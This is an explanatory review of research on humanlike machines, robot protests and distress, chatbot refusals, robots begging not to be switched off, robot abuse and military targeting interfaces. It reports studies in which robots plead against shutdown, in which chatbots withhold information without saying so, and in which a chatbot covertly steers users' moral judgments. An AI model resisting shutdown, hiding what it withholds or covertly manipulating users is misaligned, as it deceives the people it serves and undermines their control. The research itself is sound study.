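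The effect of anthropomorphism on trust varies with the setting, the agent's role and the user's culture. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, combined studies of AI agents and found stronger effects when people dealt with the agent remotely than when they were in the same place, and when the agent acted as a servant rather than a collaborator. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of research on chatbots, found that anthropomorphism increased trust more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and less in more individualistic societies.

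Based on these findings, the humanoid's advantage in the second drone experiment may have been larger than it would be in a control room, because the experiment was run online. But its participants were American, and they may have reacted less strongly than people elsewhere would. We can't tell from either meta-analysis how a uniformed operator would react to a machine that recommends killing.

More trust also doesn't necessarily mean more obedience. Much of this research measures trust as a belief that a machine is competent, well-meaning and honest. An operator might find a talking face kind without thinking it good at recognising enemy fighters. In the drone experiments, people's decisions were correlated with how intelligent they thought the machine was, and the face did not significantly raise that rating.

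*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* extends the argument to perceived risk. If a humanlike design increases trust, and people who trust a system see less risk in it, then a humanlike design should make people see less risk. The hypothesis is reasonable, and such an effect would matter a great deal for an operator who has to weigh the chance of hitting civilians, but the first two correlations don't guarantee the third. If humanlikeness and trust had a correlation of 0.5, and trust and perceived risk a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between humanlikeness and perceived risk could be anywhere from −1 to 0.5. People could even see more risk in a more humanlike machine.

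Emotional displays may be more dangerous than a face alone because they can preserve trust after a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot reacted to its own obvious error with a humanlike expression and voice. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error, apparently because it seemed to understand what had gone wrong. An adviser that looks sorry after misidentifying a target could likewise keep its operator's undeserved trust.

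The robots that gave orders in the shock and radar experiments had only scripted lines, so they could not respond to a person's reasons for refusing. If an operator objected that there might be children in a building, a system built on a current language model could offer reassurance about that building in a calm voice, which the operator might find harder to resist than a fourth request to continue. To test whether the voice itself mattered, researchers would have to give a second group the same replies as text.

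## Can a machine's protest or distress stop a harmful order?

The robots in the obedience experiments urged people to go on, but a machine can also object. The operator can then drop the order, reword it, repeat it until the machine complies, or give it to another machine. In the main series of experiments on this, a small robot begged people not to make it knock down a tower of cans it had built, and about half of them left the tower standing. There is far less evidence about orders to hurt a person.

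### A robot that begs for its tower

In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, Briggs and Scheutz had 20 students at Tufts University give spoken orders to Nao, the small humanoid robot that also served as a coach in the radar experiments. The students could order it to knock down three towers of aluminium cans. They had to have it topple at least one tower, and were told that the more cans fell, the better. Before the task, each student saw the robot put the last can on the red tower, raise its arms in triumph and say it was very proud of its work. A researcher in another room secretly controlled the robot.

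For ten students, the robot obeyed every order. For the other ten, it resisted when they told it to knock down the red tower, and its resistance grew each time they repeated the order:

1. It said, "Look, I just built the red tower!"
2. It said, "But I worked really hard on it!"
3. It said, "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made a sobbing noise.
4. It walked slowly to the tower with its head down, and sobbed again as it knocked the tower over.

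All ten students whose robot obeyed without protest had it destroy the red tower. Of the ten whose robot protested, four left the tower standing. With so few people, that difference is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test (p = .043, which the first report misprints as .4334). Eight of the ten at first responded to the protest by sending the robot to a different tower, though some later came back to the red one. The other two had saved the red tower for last, so they had no other to choose. In a second experiment, 13 more students were given the protesting robot. Eight left the red tower standing, although one of them had never ordered the robot to destroy it.

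The protest made students less comfortable ordering the robot to destroy the red tower. They rated their comfort at 5.0 on a nine-point scale, against 8.5 for students whose robot obeyed without protest. But the students who went ahead were not significantly more comfortable than those who stopped. Many of Milgram's participants also continued while visibly upset.

Students' beliefs about the robot's independence did differ. In the second experiment, those who forced it to destroy the tower were more inclined to think, correctly, that someone was controlling it remotely (an average of 3.0, against 6.1 for those who relented, where 9 meant fully autonomous). But they answered after the task, so some may have settled on this belief to excuse what they had done.

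### Does the protest need a human shape or voice?

Two follow-up experiments varied the robot's appearance or the way it protested. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had 27 students command either a Nao or an iRobot Create, a wheeled machine the researchers had raised to about the same height. This time another robot had built the tower, and the commanded robot protested on the builder's behalf. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz had 42 students command a Nao that either spoke its protest or displayed the same words on a laptop, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs.

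| Experiment | What the robot did | People who left the tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| First | Obeyed without protest | 0 of 10 |
| First | Protested aloud | 4 of 10 |
| Second | Protested aloud | 8 of 13 |
| Appearance | Humanoid protested for another robot | 4 of 13 |
| Appearance | Wheeled robot protested for another robot | 3 of 14 |
| Speech or text | Protested aloud | 8 of 21 |
| Speech or text | Protested in writing | 11 of 21 |

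Neither the human shape nor the voice made a significant difference, and students did not see more agency in the humanoid. These results are weak evidence that expressive design is irrelevant, because the appearance experiment was so small that the humanoid's true advantage could be as large as 40 percentage points. *When Robots Object* suggests that speech probably deters people slightly more than text, but its own counts show the opposite.

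The written protest was also emotional, since the robot still knelt with its head in its hands and pleaded in text. Briggs and colleagues acknowledge that they had no version without the emotional display, and none in which the robot refused without giving a reason. The experiments therefore show that the whole performance can stop some people, but not which part of it does so.

Students' explanations are only a rough guide to why they stopped. In the appearance experiment, six students said why they had left the tower standing. Five mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease, and the sixth had concluded that the robot would never knock it down. Of the 11 who stopped after reading the protest on a screen, 10 cited the robot's reluctance and one cited its crying posture.

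People may also have been more likely to relent when the tower belonged to the robot that was pleading. Across the experiments, 31 of 65 people relented when the robot pleaded for its own tower, but only 7 of 27 did when it pleaded for another robot's. The comparison is loose because the experiments differed in other ways, and Briggs and colleagues report that earlier work found no such effect. If the difference is real, it is a problem for machines meant to protect people, because a machine that objected in a war would usually be pleading for somebody else.

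In all these experiments, the worst that could happen was that some cans fell over. Briggs and Scheutz showed that a protest can make people withdraw a command, but participants gave up almost nothing by withdrawing this one, since toppling one of the other towers was enough to complete the task. An operator ordering a strike may have a superior's instructions and believe the target is dangerous, which could make the order harder to withdraw. But a child in a building is a much better reason to stop than a pile of cans, so a protest on the child's behalf might work better. We can't tell from the tower results which of these differences matters more. The only apparent victim was a machine, so the experiments are more like those in which a robot pleads not to be switched off than like Milgram's.

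### A question that sounds like consent

A machine can also respond to a harmful order in a way that makes the order seem more acceptable. Jackson and Williams give an example in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, where a person tells a robot, "I'd like you to punch Sean." The name could refer to two people, so the robot asks whether it should punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey.

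Existing dialogue software could ask which Sean the person wants punched, because it requests clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any other part of the system has checked whether punching him is permissible. A listener will interpret the question as if a person had asked it. People normally ask "which one?" only if they are willing to act on at least one of the answers, so the question implies that punching one of the Seans would be all right. If the person answers "Bailey" and the robot then refuses, the refusal doesn't remove that implication, because it might apply only to Bailey.

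Jackson and Williams tested a milder version online with 58 people. Everyone first watched a video in which a Pepper robot mentioned that an experiment was running on a laboratory computer. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7, and the average was about 2. Half of them next saw a person ask Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to choose the left or right one. The others saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Everyone then rated again how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer.

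Ratings rose more among people who had seen the exchange about knocking over a computer than among those who had not, by about one standard deviation (95 percent credible interval roughly 0.5 to 1.6). They came to think the act was more acceptable, and that the robot found it more acceptable too.

The human's request alone, rather than the robot's question, may have caused the change, since the comparison group never heard anyone ask for a computer to be knocked over. Jackson and Williams raise this possibility themselves. Testing it would require a third group that hears the same request followed by a refusal or no reply. Viewers may have assumed that a person who worked in the laboratory knew the computer was broken or worthless. The ratings also measure only what people said about someone else's order, not whether they would have given it.

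Still, this danger could arise in a targeting system. If an operator says "destroy the truck" and the machine asks "the white one or the blue one?", the question may prevent it from hitting the wrong truck but also make the decision to hit one seem settled. A designer could avoid this by having the machine check for likely casualties before asking about anything else.

### Refusals that are too weak or too harsh

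If a machine objects, its wording has to suit the offence. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 people videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper answered with a gentle question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated Pepper's harshness from 0 to 100, with 50 as the ideal.

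The rebuke was clearly too harsh for the request for a hint, and only this combination made people like the robot noticeably less. For the wallet, the rebuke seemed about right and the gentle question too weak, but the evidence for both was slight (Bayes factors just under 3). Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards mildness when unsure.

That advice makes sense if the aim is for people to like the robot. For a robot asked to help hurt someone, being too mild could be a worse mistake than giving offence. Neither reply changed how permissible people thought it would be for the robot to comply, so there is no sign here that a stern objection persuades people an act is wrong, or that a soft one makes it seem acceptable. The gentle question evidently did not have the same effect as the question about the computers, perhaps because it was about the request itself, whereas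 "left or right?" was only about the details.

### Liking a refusal and giving up the request

People now probably encounter machine refusals most often from chatbots. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 16 language models. The models complied, at least in part, 21 percent of the time. When they refused, most models usually gave ethical reasons. They seldom softened the refusal with courtesies but often offered a safer alternative.

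People, by contrast, tend to avoid openly moral reasons when they refuse. In *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, Bisel and Kramer (2014) asked 234 working adults to respond to an unethical request from a boss, colleague or subordinate, and they tended to cite company policy instead. Citing policy lets the other person back down without admitting bad intent, but it may also suggest that the act would be fine if the rules allowed it. Li and colleagues think the reason a model gives could affect whether users change their behaviour, distrust the model or rephrase the request, but they studied only the models' replies.

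Several recent experiments have studied users, mostly by asking what they thought of a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate replies to ambiguous requests, such as one for classic jokes, after reading that their own motive for asking was either innocent or malicious. People liked a flat "I can't answer that" least and preferred refusals that gave reasons or suggested another topic. Among the alternatives to full compliance, they liked partial compliance best, meaning a reply that gives vague, general information without mentioning that anything is being withheld. Partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

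But people liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. If users rate a reply highly because it gives them more of what they wanted, the rating is poor evidence that the reply will prevent harm. Partial compliance also hides the objection, so an operator who receives a vague answer may not realise there was anything to reconsider. Zheng and colleagues also found that the model's reply influenced what people thought the model should have done, whatever the motive. That fits the suspicion that a machine makes a request look more acceptable by going along with it.

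Warm refusals have been tested less directly. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to refuse dangerous requests, including ones about weapons and violence, by acknowledging the person warmly, suggesting a way to calm down, pointing to professional help and ending on a hopeful note. The quality of its refusals rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. However, another language model gave the scores, partly for features the instructions had asked for, and the replies were not shown to anyone who wanted to hurt someone. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) notes that reactions to refusals can depend on humanlike language as well as content, but these reactions may only be feelings about the chatbot.

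Whether a refusal protects the victim depends on what the user does next. A person planning a fraud might find the refusal courteous and still take the request to another chatbot, while someone who resents being lectured might drop the plan anyway. There is little evidence on these choices. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops interacting. A user who stops may have given up or gone elsewhere.

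*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who turned to language models for mental-health support, gives one reason a well-meant refusal can fail. Some users had come to the model because they distrusted professional care or could not get it, so a reply that referred them to it was of little use. The study suggests that a safeguard's real effect may depend on what happens when users push back, but nearly all the refusal experiments end before that point.

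Researchers could fill this gap with the die-roll task from the cheating experiments. Participants would ask a chatbot to report false numbers for money, and it would refuse coldly, warmly, with a moral reason or with an expression of dismay. The researchers would then record whether participants asked for honest reports, reworded the request, switched to a second chatbot or typed in the false numbers themselves.

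### The case for a machine that shows distress

An operator who orders harm from a distance may never see the victim's face or hear a cry. A machine that shows distress restores an emotional cue when the operator is deciding. It could also make up for some of the resistance lost when machines replace human subordinates.

Briggs and Scheutz also argue that if a machine refuses an order, the operator may reach the same goal by other means, and that weapons may have a control for overriding refusals. They suggest that a protest might keep people from using such an override thoughtlessly. The tower experiments give this limited support. In the first, most people who faced the protest turned to another tower, but in the appearance experiment only 13 of 27 turned away from the red tower, even temporarily. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) likewise argue that robots that take spoken orders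 need to be able to reject those that could harm people, and that the phrasing of the rejection matters.

### The case against it

One objection is that the display is deceptive, because if the machine feels nothing, its sobbing gives the operator a false reason to stop. Designers could tell operators that the distress is only a signal, but that might make it less effective. The students who thought that somebody was controlling the robot were the most willing to ignore its pleas, and trained soldiers would know who had programmed theirs. Distress can still make people uncomfortable when they know it is artificial, but discomfort did not distinguish the students who stopped from those who continued.

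The display may also be manipulative, since it works on the operator's feelings without offering an argument. After the first experiment, one student wrote of being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected. *Nudging for Good* (Borenstein and Arkin, 2016) examines whether it is ethical for robots to nurture empathy and charity even when the aim is good. A robot's sob is evidence only of how somebody designed the robot. That makes it harder to justify than a photograph of a wounded child, which also works on the operator's feelings but provides evidence about the child.

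A military can use the same techniques to push an operator toward a strike, for example by making the machine look upset when the operator hesitates. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to act as an empathetic, neutral ethics coach while steering people toward harsher or more lenient judgments of an immoral event, without revealing which.

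Each tower experiment was a single session with an unfamiliar robot, so the results don't show whether people get used to a robot's protests. A protest that stops half of the people on the first day may stop hardly any after a year. The nearest evidence comes from Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026). *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. People were also happier with false answers than with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. The system was refusing for lack of knowledge and the study measured satisfaction, so it is only weak evidence of how quickly an operator would learn to ignore protests. It does suggest that explaining objections will stop helping if a machine objects too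 often.

Finally, the machine may be wrong. Briggs and Scheutz point out that an ethical machine must perceive and judge the situation correctly before it tries to influence anyone. In the drone simulation, random disagreement led people to abandon many correct decisions. A machine that sobbed because it had mistaken fighters for farmers could cause the same kind of error, and its operator might find the sobbing harder to question than a line of text.

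### Distress compared with a plain description of the victim

A machine could also object without showing any feeling. Before a strike, it might say in an even voice that two children are in the north room and that the explosion would probably kill both. This restores some of the awareness that the operator loses at a distance, and it directs attention to the people at risk. If the machine shows distress, the operator may feel sorry for the machine, as several of the students did, and may avoid that feeling by switching to a machine that doesn't cry.

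A description also gives the operator something to check or act on. They can look at the north room again, ask when the sensor last detected the children, or choose a smaller weapon. The description can influence them whether or not they think machines have feelings. If it is false, someone can show that later, which is much harder with a display of distress.

People can read an accurate description of the harm and carry on. When people used the profit dial, the word "cheating" restrained them more than an exact preview of the false reports did. So "Two children will probably die" may restrain an operator more than "estimated collateral: 2", though both give the same number. If neither wording has much effect, adding a display of concern might help.

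None of the tower experiments or refusal studies compares showing distress with describing the victim's pain, and a direct test involving harm to a person may not exist. Researchers could adapt the shock experiments so that the robot responds to an order by obeying silently, showing distress, describing the victim's pain in a neutral voice, or doing both. If adding distress to the description raised the share of people who withdrew their order from 30 to 50 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 90 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the largest tower experiment. Some of the robot's objections should be mistaken, so that researchers could also see which kind of machine people wrongly obey.

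## Does an expressive machine become harder to mistreat?

In the tower experiments, students could make a robot sob but could not damage it. Other researchers have asked people to give a robot electric shocks, smash it with a hammer or switch it off for good. Many participants felt sorry for the robot or hesitated, but went ahead when an experimenter told them to. More participants spared a robot when they were free to choose.

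### Shocks and hammers

In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) ran a version of Milgram's experiment with a robot as the learner. Twenty students and employees of Eindhoven University of Technology sat facing a robot that could speak, shake its arms and show emotions on its face. As the shocks grew stronger, the robot moved more violently, complained of pain and refused to continue.

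All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts, compared with 40 percent in the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, where the learner was in the same room. A robot without a face or voice could not have received a stronger final shock, so on this measure the expressive features gave no protection. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but they always continued when the experimenter urged them to.

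In a second experiment, Bartneck and Hu gave 25 students a cheap toy robot that crawled towards a flashlight. They adjusted its light sensors so that it followed the light well for some students and veered to one side for others. After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter then gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it could not pass on its "genes".

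Students damaged all 25 robots. They hit the clumsy robots about three times as often as the capable ones, but did not break them into significantly more pieces. Perhaps the capable robots seemed more alive, or just more expensive. Bartneck and Hu also suggest that some students may have struck one hard blow as a mercy killing, so fewer blows would not mean less damage. They had planned to measure how long students hesitated, but a camera fault left most of the recordings without sound. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) acknowledge in *The morality of abusing a robot* that the experiment may have measured obedience rather than a willingness to abuse robots.

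What people are told about a robot can also make them reluctant to harm it. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher, had people watch small insect-like toys called Hexbugs and then asked them to smash one. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) reports that they hesitated significantly longer if the toy had been given a personal name or a lifelike backstory. A designer could therefore make people more reluctant to strike a plain machine by giving it a backstory.

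### Switching off a robot that asks to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the puzzle game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The robot gave either good or bad advice, and either asked politely before making a suggestion or insisted it was its turn. Participants knew that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. They were free to leave it on, but all 38 people in the analysis switched it off.

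Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, gave participants a more open choice. The 85 participants spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with the humanoid robot Nao. Nao joked and talked about itself with half of them and kept to the task with the others. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. In half of the sessions, Nao objected, saying it was scared of the dark.

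Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The times below show how long the others took to switch it off.

| Experiment | Robot's manner | Did it plead? | Average hesitation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCat | Good advice, polite | Yes | 34.5 |
| iCat | Good advice, pushy | Yes | 15.3 |
| iCat | Bad advice, polite | Yes | 17.7 |
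| iCat | Bad advice, pushy | Yes | 11.8 |
| Nao | Chatty and personal | Yes | 6.2 |
| Nao | Impersonal | Yes | 14.4 |
| Nao | Chatty and personal | No | 5.1 |
| Nao | Impersonal | No | 4.3 |

The two experiments found opposite effects of friendliness. People took longer to switch off the polite iCat, but when the Nao objected, they switched off the chatty version faster than the impersonal one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to take longer with the chatty version. They suggest that a sudden plea from an impersonal machine puzzled people, who needed time to make sense of it. If so, people can hesitate out of confusion as well as sympathy.

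Both sets of times have weaknesses. Each iCat group had only eight or 11 people, and the clock ran while the robot was begging, so longer times may partly reflect people listening to more of its pleas. Horstmann and colleagues started timing after the objection, but their averages left out the most reluctant people, those who spared the robot.

The number of people who left Nao on is better evidence. Of the 14 who did, eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. People liked Nao more when it was chatty and felt more stressed afterwards, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on.

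Every participant switched iCat off, although it begged as Nao did. The two studies used different robots and tasks, but they also gave different instructions. The iCat experimenter told participants to switch the robot off, while the Nao experimenter only said they could. An operator under orders is closer to the iCat participants' situation. Participants also lost nothing by leaving Nao on.

### Choosing between a robot and people

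Sparing a robot is more serious when a person suffers as a result. Nijssen and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine they could save a group of injured humans by putting one individual at risk. That individual was a human, a humanoid robot or an obviously mechanical robot. Some participants first read stories describing the robot as compassionate, or as having thoughts and experiences of its own.

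The more human a robot seemed, the less willing people were to sacrifice it to save injured humans, and some said they would rather sacrifice the humans, according to *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a summary from LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers works. A later paper, *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, links this result to emotions in particular, since people were less likely to sacrifice a robot if they believed it had them. In *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a summary from Radboud University, Nijssen questions whether it is desirable for a robot's appearance to interfere with its purpose of helping people.

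Participants were responding to an imaginary dilemma about strangers, and the stories described the robot as having feelings. An operator who knows that a robot feels nothing might choose differently. Still, the experiment shows how concern for a machine may endanger people when both are at risk.

People also object to violence against robots when they are only watching. Bartneck and Keijsers used footage from Corridor Digital's parody of robot-testing videos. In the original footage, men insult, kick and finally shoot at an actor. In the finished film, a computer-generated robot replaces the actor and makes the same movements. The researchers excluded people who found the clips unrealistic or had seen them before. Of those who remained, 59 had rated 14 clips with the human victim and 68 had rated the same clips with the robot.

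Viewers rated the abuse on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required), giving it an average of 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot. The difference was not significant, and the data make a gap of more than about a third of a point unlikely. But each person saw only one kind of victim. Viewers may have judged the robot's treatment by the standards they apply to machines, and someone who saw both versions might have considered shooting the human far worse.

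Two further clips showed the victim fighting back. Viewers found this less acceptable from the robot (2.99) than from the human (3.74). Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves, much as many people think about animals. They also infer from this difference that viewers had condemned the earlier abuse because they saw the robot as humanlike, not because they disapproved of bullying in general. That does not follow, because the people attacked were human in both clips.

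### Soldiers who name their robots

Bomb-disposal teams send robots towards explosives so that a person does not have to go. If an operator becomes reluctant to risk the robot, somebody may have to put on a protective suit and go instead. Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists for *The Quiet Professional* to learn how operators regard their robots.

The soldiers insisted that a robot was a tool, but many had named theirs. One sergeant called his robot Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it took bombs apart. A team that often slept in its truck called its robot Danielle, so that the youngest member would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". Some described a sense of loss when a robot blew up, and *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a University of Washington summary by Armstrong, mentions robot funerals. But one soldier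 said that the most common feelings were anger and frustration, because robots lost radio contact or started spinning in circles.

These robots did not look like people or animals, so expressive design cannot explain the operators' attachment, and removing a machine's face would not prevent attachment like this. Operators tended to name robots they had worked with for longer, and some linked their affection to the dangerous work the robots did in their place.

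Despite these feelings, operators told Carpenter that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. When she asked the sergeant who had named his robot Elly whether it had ever affected his, he answered "yes and no". He would always risk a robot before a person, but he disliked losing a familiar one because he would have to learn the quirks of its replacement. Another specialist said that losing a robot brought him a step closer to having to leave the truck himself. An operator could therefore be reluctant to lose a robot without feeling any affection for it.

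The interviews are good evidence of what operators felt, but weaker evidence of what they did. Several took pride in putting their emotions aside during a mission, so they may not have noticed, or wanted to admit, that their feelings affected their decisions. Mission records could show whether operators who had spent months with one robot held it back more often than those with a new one.

Carpenter worries that soldiers may hesitate more if future robots resemble people or animals. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she says in Armstrong's article. Her interviews don't show this, since operators reported attachment but no effect on their decisions. The dilemmas used by Nijssen and colleagues give her worry some support, but in those, sparing the robot meant harm to strangers. A bomb-disposal operator who spares the robot usually endangers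 a teammate or themselves.

### Does cruelty to machines carry over to people?

Darling has argued that there may be a case for protecting sociable robots by law, as many countries protect animals. One of her reasons resembles Kant's argument that people who get used to being cruel to animals become harder towards other people. Her argument assumes that people respond to a lifelike machine partly as if it were alive, that mistreating it changes their habits or feelings, and that this change affects how they treat humans.

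There is good support for the first assumption. People have hesitated to strike toys, pitied a robot that seemed scared of the dark and condemned attacks on a computer-generated robot. But they still distinguish robots from people. All the participants in Eindhoven gave the robot the strongest shock, while most people in the comparable Milgram experiment refused to give it to a man. If people keep making that distinction, it could stop cruelty to machines from spreading to people.

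The second assumption is less certain because mistreating a machine could have opposite effects. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes "practice", in which insulting a chatbot makes someone more likely to insult people, from "relief", in which it lets them work off their anger. Practice is more likely on the existing evidence, according to the paper. People may also treat the machine as a separate case and behave no differently afterwards.

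Experiments on cooperation offer some evidence for the third assumption. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 American adults play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player can gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The partner was always a computer program, but some participants believed it was a person. All participants then played ten rounds with a real human.

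People who had played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the human afterwards. In the first experiment, this may have been partly because they doubted that the new partner was real. The second experiment removed that difference in suspicion, but the odds of cooperating were still about a quarter lower, which would reduce a 60 percent chance of cooperating to roughly 53 percent. Lower empathy for the bot explained part of the effect.

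People whose first partner had always cooperated were more cooperative with the next one, whether they had believed the first was a bot or a human. In the second experiment, however, this benefit disappeared within a few rounds, while the effect of a partner who had always betrayed them lasted longer.

These results show that dealing with a machine can change how people treat a stranger a few minutes later. They do not show that being cruel to a machine makes people crueler to each other, because Harrell and Traeger varied what people believed about their partner and how that partner treated them, and did not assign anyone to be cruel or kind. A direct test would randomly assign people to torment a lifelike robot, look after it or do something unrelated, and then measure how they treated a person, preferably weeks later. Comparing people who kick robots with people who don't would not be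 enough, because those who kick them may already have been more aggressive.

The bots in the cooperation experiments also had no face or voice. If low empathy explains why people cooperated less afterwards, a more expressive machine might do less damage, provided that people treated it well. If they abused it, their empathy might make the experience more like practice for abusing a person. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

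According to Bartneck and Keijsers, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that abusing a robot can be wrong because of what it expresses about the abuser's character, whether or not it leads to later harm. On this view, someone who enjoys making a robot scream is being cruel even if they never hurt a person. But Sparrow doesn't give people equivalent credit for being kind to robots. He argues that virtue requires practical wisdom, including a correct understanding of what one is dealing with, while a person can be vicious without it.

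The same act can express different things, which complicates Sparrow's argument. Boston Dynamics employees kicked a robot dog in a 2015 video to demonstrate its balance, but many viewers thought the kicks were abusive. The argument applies more clearly to someone who kicks a robot for pleasure than to an engineer or a student following instructions. It is also not a prediction about how any of them will treat people.

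### Hurting a machine and hurting someone through it

An operator who is unwilling to smash a robot might still order it to shoot someone. If the order doesn't put the robot in danger, sympathy for it gives the operator no reason to hold back. The switch-off and hammer experiments, in which the robot is the victim, therefore provide little evidence about whether people would order a robot to harm someone else.

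Reluctance to hurt a robot and reluctance to hurt a person through one are probably linked, because both partly depend on character. In Darling's Hexbug experiment, people who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring sympathy for others hesitated longer before striking. In the 2022 shock experiments, people with more psychopathic traits ordered more shocks. Someone who refuses to hurt a robot may therefore be less likely than average to hurt a person through one. But this would be a difference between people, and it does not mean that a sadder face on the robot would make the same operator more careful with human lives.

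Greater concern for the robot could make an operator more dangerous to people. A soldier who is attached to a robot might be quicker to use force against someone who tries to destroy it. This is speculation, but it would fit the answers Nijssen and colleagues collected, in which making a robot seem more human led some people to put it before injured humans.

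## What should military interfaces show the people who direct force?

Many of the people who choose military targets work at a screen, not beside a robot they could grow fond of, and most of what they know about a strike comes from that screen. Mary Cummings argued in 2006 that such screens can make killing easier. Experiments support parts of her argument, but not her claim about friendly-looking software. The targeting tools that the US military uses in 2026 also have little in common with the talking faces in laboratory studies.

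### How a screen can become a moral buffer

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes several ways a weapons interface can separate operators from the harm they cause. The most obvious is physical distance. Cummings cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reported that soldiers have often refused to kill in hand-to-hand combat but almost never refused to fire from far away.

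Equipment can create emotional distance from the enemy, as can regarding them as less than human. A video screen or thermal sight shows a person as a shape, and Grossman compared the effect to a computer game.

People may also feel that the machine is in charge. When a system acts on its own and gives little feedback, they start to treat it as an agent. Pilots, for example, ask about their autopilot, "Why did it do that?" Cummings gives the example of APACHE, hospital software that predicts when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who follows its prediction could feel that the computer decided to end life support.

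Finally, an interface can have the wrong tone. Cummings reproduces a screen from a military strike-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She argues that such a figure could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they are planning. She considers whether a friendly figure might relieve the stress of the job, but thinks making the task more fun is the wrong way to do that.

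Cummings makes this argument without comparing planners who had the dog with planners who did not. The dog only helped people use the software, so they could hardly blame it for choosing a target, and any effect would have to come from the mood it created. The nearest evidence is from the online game, in which a smiling emoji that could only watch had little effect on players' sense of control, but nobody could get hurt there. A direct test would have officers plan simulated strikes near civilians, with either the dog or a plain question mark in the corner of the screen, and compare how many civilian deaths they accepted.

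### Distance and the sight of the victim

Cummings supports her point about distance with Milgram's results. When the learner was out of sight, 35 percent of participants refused to go on, compared with 70 percent when they could see him. The 70 percent figure seems to come from a version in which participants had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate. When he only sat in the same room, 60 percent refused. That is still a large difference, but a learner in the room could also see the participant, whereas a victim on a camera feed can't see the operator.

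Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) tested remote killing more directly. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up insects on a conveyor belt. Each student received ten ladybugs in capsules and had to kill at least two. Some sat two feet from the machine. The others operated it from another room, watching and listening over a video link, and half of them believed the machine was on the other side of the country. The machine was fake, and no insects died.

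Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than those in another room. Among those in the other room, believing that the machine was thousands of miles away made no significant difference to how many they killed. Rutchick and colleagues conclude that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. If the same is true of weapons, moving a drone crew from a neighbouring country to another continent would have little effect on its willingness to kill.

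The experiment gives less reason to think cameras help, since the remote students killed more insects even though they had live pictures and sound. But it had no group without video, so the video link may have reduced the effect of remoteness without removing it. Students in a separate room may also have felt less observed. The task also involved killing insects, which most people do without much thought.

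The way a screen shows people may also affect how willing an operator is to harm them. Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, found that people behaved more selfishly towards others whose image a filter had blurred. A thermal camera blurs people far more, and a coloured symbol on a map shows nothing of their appearance. The finding may not apply to military operators, however, because selfishness is very different from killing and an operator who orders a strike usually gains nothing from it.

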